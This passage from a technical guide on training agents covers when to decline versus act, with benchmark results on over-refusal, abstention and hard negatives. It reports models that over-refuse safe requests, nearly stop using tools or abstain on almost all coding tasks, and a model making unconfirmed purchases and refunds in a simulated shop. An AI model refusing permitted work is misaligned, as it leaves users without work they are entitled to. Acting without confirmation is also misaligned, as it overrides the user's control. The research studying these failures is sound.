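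The missing-tool examples also show that a decline example teaches the model a specific cue for declining. The model learned to decline when a tool was missing, but BFCL always offers a function with a plausible name. Near misses are closer to that situation. In another BFCL comparison, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) found that every irrelevance error by three fine-tuned models involved a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request.

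The near-miss result may partly reflect how Kovalenko and Redchych chose their examples. They kept only candidates that the original model already declined, and they trained on its own answers, so the data may have preserved an existing skill more than it taught a new one. The gain also came with more unconfirmed actions in a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, where the model made 64 purchases, cancellations and refunds without the user's confirmation over 547 tasks, compared with 24 for the filtered mix.

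The same recipe can affect other models very differently. With the missing-tool examples, Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shop's tools. Its calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, and its success rate from 35.4% to 17.4%.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses requests that are deliberately close to what the tools can do. The model must choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that it cannot answer, and answering directly, which is always wrong in this test. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation on ordinary tool-use data, then tried two additions. One version added examples of asking and declining to the imitation data, with two tool-calling examples for every such example. The other added a stage of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method related to DPO, using pairs with the right response as the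 preferred one and a randomly chosen wrong response as the rejected one. To protect the model's ability to call tools, they added an equal number of pairs with a correct call as the preferred response and a damaged call as the rejected one.

| Training | When2Call: no call, although a tool fits | When2Call: call, although no tool fits | BFCL: correct calls | BFCL: irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
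| Ordinary tool-use data | 2.6% | 41.5% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| With asking and declining, by imitation | 11.7% | 21.8% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| With the RPO stage | 23.4% | 8.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Ross and colleagues conclude from the BFCL results that RPO balances the two errors better than imitation. Their own When2Call results are less favourable, because the RPO model failed to choose a needed call almost a quarter of the time. If both errors count equally, the RPO model does better than the original model only when more than 38% of requests have no suitable tool.

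Two things likely explain why BFCL did not show this increase. First, its score for correct calls also depends on the arguments, so better arguments could have offset the additional declines. Second, the When2Call figures come from comparing the probabilities of four fixed answers, a method that Ross and colleagues found can underestimate models that saw similar phrasings in training. When the models wrote their own responses, the RPO model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the kinds of response, was 66.1 instead of 52.4. Needless declines may therefore be less common in practice, but the researchers do not break down the errors for written responses.

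### Over-refusal in safety training

Needless declining by chatbots is called over-refusal. The standard tests for it, XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024), include safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer process.

A small share of refusal examples can be enough to make a model safe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training with about 5% refusal examples led to safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts.

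*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the amount of general data for a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model. *STAR-1* (2025) supplemented 1,000 harmful requests with as many as 915 safe requests that resemble harmful ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) applied DPO after imitation training to a model that answers in Hausa.

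| Change in training | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: political refusals added | 26.3% to 0.1% | 2.0% to 74.0% |
| Portuguese model: refusals reduced from 76% to 42% of the mix | 0% to 12.5% | 32.4% to 5.9% |
| Two reasoning models: safe lookalikes added | 6.0% to 9.7% | 31.1% to 21.9% |
| Hausa model: DPO added after imitation | 0% to 0% | 40.5% to 11.0% |

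The levels can't be compared between rows because the tests differ. The Portuguese results are very uncertain because they come from 16 harmful and 34 safe requests, with one training run per mix. The 12.5% figure is two unsafe responses. With more general data, refusals of safe requests rose from two to four, which could easily be chance. Adding general data also increased the total amount of training. Still, the fall from 11 refusals of safe requests to two is large enough to take seriously.

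The Hausa result is the only one in which over-refusal fell without unsafe responses rising. The paper's explanation, that DPO widened the gap between preferred refusals and rejected compliance, is incomplete because that alone should make a model refuse more. Unless the pairs also rejected needless refusals, likelihood displacement may explain the drop. Fewer refusals also do not guarantee helpful answers. Before DPO, the model refused 40.5% of the safe requests and was helpful on only 18%, leaving about 41% where it did neither.

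Adding refusals does not always improve safety. *DataRx* (2026) found that models with better safety scores generally refused more XSTest prompts. But when the safety data came from BeaverTails, increasing its share made the models less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy examples. The wording of the examples also affects needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples and found fewer needless refusals at every size when the target response gave the reason for declining without a statement of refusal.

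### Training to say "I don't know"

To teach a model to decline factual questions it can't answer, developers usually ask it a set of questions, record which ones it answers correctly, and train it to answer those and decline the rest. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that this can make a model decline too often or keep inventing answers. The share of decline examples depends on how hard the questions are. If the model gets 30% of a hard set right, 70% of its training examples will teach it to decline, even if users mostly ask easier questions. The labels can also be wrong by chance, because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

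Training with no decline examples is also risky. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%, so models confidently answered mathematics problems that had no answer. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost refusal behaviour, with a small loss of accuracy on solvable problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) instead used about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in the initial fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, to avoid biasing the model towards either answering or declining.

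The share of decline examples in the whole dataset can be misleading if those examples have a recognisable format. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on general instructions mixed with a few multiple-choice questions about people. These questions did not contain enough information to answer, so the right option was always "unknown". Rath then tested the models on school science questions with an added option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct.

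| Decline examples in the training data | Questions on which the model chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.0% |
| 0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 63.0% |
| 2% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 84.8% |
| 7% | 95.4% |
| 5%, in matched pairs | 36.4% |

Without the "unknown" option, most of these models answered about as accurately as before. They had learned to abstain whenever they saw the option, which Rath calls option capture. The base-rate calculation can explain this if it counts only the added examples that offered the option. Decline examples made up only 1% of the data but 100% of that group.

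The matched pairs split the examples equally, placing each question without enough information beside a version that contained the missing fact and had a person as the answer. The model still chose "unknown" almost every time on new questions about people. This may be because "unknown" was the right answer half the time, while each of the two people was right only a quarter of the time. A model that cannot use the added fact would then give "unknown" a probability of 50%. At Rath's sampling temperature of 0.3, which favours likely answers, it would choose "unknown" 83% of the time. A web agent has the same problem, since "None" is always the same output while the right button changes from page to page.

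A model can also learn to decline only when the prompt contains a recognisable cue, instead of whenever it should. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

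But a model can refuse often without being over-cautious. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to decline questions about an image when the image did not contain enough evidence to answer them. Imitation and ORPO raised the refusal rate on these questions to between 84% and 95%, and the researchers detected no needless refusals on a control set of answerable questions. The answerable and unanswerable questions may have been easier to tell apart in this study.

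### Paired contrast examples

A paired contrast example consists of two nearly identical training cases, one to answer and one to decline. For the shopping agent, both could use the same page with an iPhone 16 on it. The agent should click if the request is for an iPhone 16 and output "None" if it is for an iPhone 14. In preference training, the right output in each case is the rejected answer in the other, so the agent learns to avoid both needless declines and wrong purchases.

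Suppose that the agent's leaning towards "None" is a weighted sum of features of the page and request, written $\phi(x)$. When the two preference pairs have equal gradient weights, their combined update is proportional to

$$\phi(x_{\text{decline}}) - \phi(x_{\text{answer}})$$

Features that the two cases share, such as a crowded page, cancel out, leaving the difference in whether the requested phone matches one on the page. Such features may not cancel out when decline examples are collected separately. If most of those examples happen to come from crowded pages, the agent can learn to decline there.

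The balance between the two kinds of pair has a different effect in DPO than in imitation. Suppose the agent cannot tell a group of cases apart, and a share $q$ of the pairs prefers "None" to a click while the rest prefer the click. By the same calculation as for reversed labels, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of "None" over a click by

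$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If half the pairs prefer "None", this factor is 1 and the agent keeps its original tendency to decline, whereas imitation would move it towards declining half the time. If 60% of the pairs prefer "None" and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 58. Training may stop before the agent changes that much, but a modest imbalance can still cause a large shift.

Training too heavily towards answering can also do damage. Kovalenko and Redchych continued training their filtered model on 996 pairs that preferred a tool call to a stock refusal, with no pairs that preferred declining. They used a loss that lowers the probability of the rejected text. Accuracy on BFCL's irrelevance prompts dropped to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a model that had continued with imitation alone.

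The safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers both helping and declining, but very unevenly. Of its 58,272 preference pairs, 53,184 teach the model to prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal, and only 5,088 come from harmful requests. The model rarely complied with harmful requests after imitation training, so most of them produced no wrong response to reject. When the model did not refuse a safe request by itself, the researchers forced a refusal and used it as the rejected response. These refusals may be improbable under the policy, which would make them the kind of easy negative that causes squeezing.

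*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested the balance more directly, using mixes of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at over-refusal. It chose 1,200 of each as the best compromise.

Using fewer decline examples is simpler and can work well when the main problem is an inflated base rate, but it gives the model less practice at recognising when to decline. In the BFCL results, filtering alone led to more wrong calls than the original model made. Adding near-miss declines reversed most of that increase without causing more needless declines, although the near-miss examples were not strictly paired.

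Targeted examples may also reduce needless refusals with less data. Earlier in the Portuguese model's development, Menezes and colleagues added 1,500 general examples, and needless refusals fell from 17 to 8 of 34 safe requests. They then added 135 helpful answers, including repeated examples about people in crisis, and the number fell to 4. Correct refusals of harmful requests rose from 14 to 15 of 16, but the test is too small to rule out a loss of safety.

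Contrast examples need careful checking, because a small change may not make a request impossible. If the user asks for "the newest iPhone you have", removing the iPhone 17 from the page makes the iPhone 16 the right answer, not "None". Ross and colleagues checked 50 of their synthetic requests that the model should decline. No request was answerable with the tools provided, but nine had other faults, such as vague wording or a reference to something the request did not mention.

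## Running the sweep and reading the result

Checking examples by hand is also the first step in choosing $n$, $k$ and $g$, because no setting makes up for wrong labels. Even then, a sweep can pick the wrong values. Larger values usually add training data as well as change its content, a single run may do well by luck, and a benchmark with a valid target on every page counts every "None" as a failure.

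### Before the first run

For the audit, the developer can draw about 100 mined negatives from each of several positions in the ranking, such as the hardest, the fifth and the twentieth. A person who sees the whole page then judges whether each would have been an acceptable answer. Acceptable answers are most common at the top of the ranking, so a single sample from the whole list would understate the error rate at $k = 1$. If 10 of 100 negatives are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. If none are, the rate could still be as high as 3%. The decline examples need the same check.

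The test needs cases with and without a valid target, preferably from real requests. The developer should choose settings on one part of these cases and leave the rest untouched until the end.

A reasonable starting point for an agent is four sampled actions per step, one negative, and decline examples in about the proportion expected in use. It is easier to fix this proportion, $s$, than to fix $g$, because raising $k$ may also add examples that have a target. If each original example leads to $m$ training examples with a target, the required number is

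$$g = \frac{m\,s}{1-s}$$

If each of Triton's 20 hard negatives produced one example with a target, $m$ is 21, and a 5% share requires $g$ to be about 1.1.

The developer needs two control runs to tell whether the hard negatives caused an improvement. One uses random wrong answers in place of hard ones, and the other continues imitation training for the same number of steps.

### Varying one setting at a time

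The developer can now vary $n$, then $k$ at the best $n$, then the share of decline examples at the best $n$ and $k$. Doubling the values, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, covers a wide range in a few runs. Four values of $n$, four of $k$ and five shares require 11 different configurations, compared with 80 for a full grid.

The drawback of this saving is that the best value of one setting can depend on another. For example, keeping three candidates instead of the top one lowers the mislabelled share, so a pool that looks too large at $k = 1$ may be fine at $k = 3$. Testing the best two values of each setting in all eight combinations will catch most such cases, and the last sweep will already have covered at least two of the eight.

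Every run should have the same number of training steps, the same batch size and a learning-rate schedule that ends at the last step. Otherwise, a setting could look several points better just because it added training. When Peng and colleagues used half or three-quarters of the imitation training and kept the later stages, final step success was 50.8% and 53.4%, compared with 58.7% for the full version.

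Runs with the same number of steps can repeat their data a different number of times. With 7,000 situations and 1,000 steps of 64 pairs, a run with $k = 1$ goes through its data about nine times, while a run with $k = 5$ in separate pairs goes through it less than twice. If the $k = 5$ run scores higher, the $k = 1$ run may have overfitted. In that case, saved checkpoints would show that its score peaked earlier in training.

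### How many seeds

The random seed determines the order of the training examples and any random starting values. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe.

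They also give a formula for the number of runs $N$ that each setting needs. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with 90% power requires

$$N \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per setting, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. This $\sigma$ is a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, one of which went badly.

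Those runs used imitation, and preference training from a fixed starting model can vary much less between seeds. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives only two runs per setting to detect a difference of 2 points. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, although its effect on a later GRPO stage varied.

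An overall score can hide some of the variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs of KTO, a preference-training method, scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions about sequences of four events, but both scored 14.5% on sequences of six. The shopping agent's developer should therefore compare seeds separately on pages with and without a target.

Changing the hardware can also change the scores. When Hu and colleagues repeated ten of their LastFM configurations on a different type of graphics processor, the results moved by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Keeping the two or four most likely of 15 negatives, rather than the top three, changed accuracy by less than half a point, too little to show which number is best.

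It is practical to train the starting configuration with three to five seeds, estimate $\sigma$, and then work out which differences the sweep can detect. Pairing the runs can reduce how many are needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained models to describe their own internal states, compared each DPO model with the imitation model trained on the same seed. Over five seeds, the average gain on one quality score was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. In a sweep of preference data, every setting can start from the same few imitation models. This works less well if $k$ and $g$ change the imitation data, as they did in Triton.

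Choosing the best result introduces another error. If nine equally good settings are each run once and their scores have a $\sigma$ of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The developer should therefore retrain the winner and the starting configuration with new seeds and compare them on the untouched test cases.

### What to log

The training loss and the average reward gap are not enough, because both can improve while the policy gets worse. Three other measurements help to locate the problem:

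- The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, recorded separately on a fixed set of pairs that the policy does not train on, to show whether the preferred answer is losing probability.
- The share of unresolved negatives, which are rejected answers at least as probable as the preferred one. If this share is close to zero before training, the mining has mostly found mistakes that the policy does not make. If it rises during training, the policy is losing distinctions that it had.
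- The rate of declining, recorded separately for cases with and without a target.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the rate of declining belongs on this list. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests, 0 for code that failed and 0.1 for abstaining. By the end of training, the model gave wrong answers on 1.0% of validation samples, but it abstained on 97.5% and solved 1.5%. On a second benchmark, it abstained on all 400 tasks.

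The policy became over-conservative even though its reward favoured acting. The untrained model was wrong on about 62% of samples, so attempting every task could have earned an average reward of up to 0.38, nearly four times the reward for always abstaining. On tasks where every attempt failed, abstaining was the only response that earned a reward, and the model probably generalised this behaviour to tasks it could have solved.

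### Comparing two policies

Suppose a sweep leaves two shopping agents, policy A and policy B, and B was trained on more decline examples. The developer tests both on 800 cases with a valid target and 200 without one.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Target present: right action | 560 | 520 |
| Target present: wrong action | 200 | 80 |
| Target present: declined | 40 | 200 |
| No target: wrong action | 100 | 20 |
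| No target: declined | 100 | 180 |
| Precision | 65% | 84% |
| Recall | 70% | 65% |
| Overall success | 66% | 70% |

Precision is the share of a policy's actions that were correct. For policy A, that is 560 of 860. Recall is the share of valid targets that the policy acted on correctly. Overall success also counts declining as correct when there was no target.

A would score 70% and B 65% on a benchmark containing only the 800 cases with a target. That benchmark would count B's 160 additional declines as failures and omit the other 200 cases, where B made 80 fewer wrong purchases.

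The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong action is. If a right action is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0, the totals are

$$V_A = 560 - 300c, \qquad V_B = 520 - 100c$$

B is better when $200c > 40$, or $c > 0.2$. A wrong purchase that takes a return and a refund to undo will usually pass this threshold, but opening the wrong product page may not if the user can go back.

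The threshold also depends on how often the target is missing. If the agents keep the same error rates on each type of case, it changes as follows:

| Share of cases without a target | B is better once $c$ exceeds | Higher overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | A |
| 5% | 0.29 | A |
| 20% | 0.20 | B |
| 50% | 0.09 | B |

The first row shows that B could have come out ahead on the 800 cases alone if the benchmark had penalised a wrong click more than a needless decline. The ranking by overall success reverses when about 11% of cases have no target, so a developer who expects 5% should not use the unweighted result from this test.

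With 1,000 cases, the threshold of 0.2 is also uncertain. If the two agents' errors are independent, B's loss of 40 right actions has a margin of error of about 37, so the threshold could be from near zero to about 0.4. Comparing the agents case by case would usually narrow this range.

The same values determine when a well-calibrated agent should act. If its chance of being right is $p$, acting is worth $p - (1-p)c$, which is positive when

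$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks state such a threshold in their instructions, because the usual scoring gives no credit for "I don't know". Its example confidence thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9, but by the formula above, the penalty at 75% should be 3.

### Testing whether declining is selective

The totals suggest that Policy B's 200 needless declines were on pages where it would have clicked wrongly anyway, rather than spread over easy and difficult pages alike. On the 800 cases, B made 120 fewer wrong clicks than A and only 40 fewer right ones. But A and B are different models, so this comparison cannot show what B would have done on the pages it declined.

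The forced-answer test measures this directly. In their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained one model to write programs and another to look for errors in them, and they adjusted the rewards during training. The programming model learned to abstain on many tasks. The researchers then blocked the text it used to abstain, so that it had to attempt every task, and counted the failures.

| Test tasks | Failures on tasks where it had abstained | Failures on all tasks |
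|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 86% | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench | 99% | 85% |

The model abstained mostly on tasks it would have failed. Comparing the abstained tasks with all tasks understates the difference, because "all tasks" includes the abstained ones. If the model abstained on a third of the validation tasks, its failure rate on the rest would be about 44%. These results come from one training run, and blocking a response may make the forced answers worse.

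On the validation set, 14% of the forced answers were right, so attempting the tasks the policy abstained on would be worthwhile only if $c$ were below $0.14/0.86$, or about 0.16.

Selective abstention can still lower a policy's score, depending on the values the measure assigns to each outcome. On LiveCodeBench, Agarwal and colleagues' model scored below the untrained one on their overall value measure, which they attribute to its abstaining more often. That measure gave 0.1 for abstaining and 0.5 for a wrong answer that a second model caught. Where the second model catches most errors, a wrong answer is therefore worth more than an abstention. A developer without a second model to check answers would need different values.

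For the shopping agent, the developer can take the 200 pages where policy B declined even though there was a target, and remove "None" from its options so that it has to click something. When B chooses to act on pages with a target, it is right 87% of the time. If the forced clicks are also right about 87% of the time, B is declining without regard to difficulty. If only 40 of the 200 (20%) are right, B is declining mostly on pages it would have gotten wrong.

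The 180 correct declines also matter when deciding whether to make B less cautious. Suppose 174 of the 200 forced clicks are right. Removing "None" everywhere would then add 174 right actions but also 206 wrong ones, including the 180 on pages with no target. This would be worthwhile only if $c$ were below about 0.84. A smaller adjustment to the "None" logit may recover many of the right clicks with fewer wrong ones.

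In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) turn a similar test into a single number, the Refusal Index. They ask a model factual questions, then repeat only the refused ones with an instruction to answer. They estimate the rank correlation between the model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong, using the rates of refusal and error and how often refusal and error coincide. The estimate assumes that the two chances follow a joint distribution called a Gaussian copula. A high index means that the model refuses mainly the questions it would get wrong.

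The index is useful because it depends much less than other scores on how often the model refuses. When the researchers used four prompts to make five models more or less cautious, the index varied by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for an F-score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones. If two values of $g$ give similar indices but different rates of declining, $g$ has mainly changed how readily the agent declines, which the developer can also change without retraining by adjusting the "None" logit. The index needs questions that have a right answer, so for the shopping agent it applies only to pages with a target.

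### From symptom to setting

The table below starts from what the developer can observe. Some problems call for a change outside $n$, $k$ and $g$.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls while the loss falls, and the share of unresolved negatives rises | Easy negatives dominate an averaged loss | Reduce $k$ to about 3, or use the softmax loss |
| Preferred answers lose probability while the reward gap widens | Training against similar answers pulls the right ones down too | Add an anchor |
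| Few negatives are unresolved at the start, and hard negatives do no better than random ones | The negatives are not mistakes that the policy makes | Sample negatives from the policy, then increase $n$ |
| The agent avoids one kind of valid target, such as sponsored listings | Mislabelled negatives | Remove equivalent answers, then reduce $n$ |
| Needless declines rise, and forced answers are mostly right | Too many decline examples | Reduce $g$, or lower the "None" logit |
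| Needless declines rise, and forced answers are mostly wrong | The agent cannot tell the options apart | Keep $g$ and improve the negatives |
| The agent acts when there is no target | Too few decline examples, or examples that are too easy | Add near-miss decline examples, then increase $g$ |
| Seeds differ more than settings do | The sweep is too small to rank the settings | Keep the settings and add seeds or test cases |

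Several of these problems can occur together, so after each change the developer should check that it moved the expected measurement. If excess decline examples were the cause, reducing $g$ should make the agent click more often on pages with a target, and most of the additional clicks should be correct. If most of the additional clicks are wrong, the developer should restore $g$ and look again at the hardest negatives.
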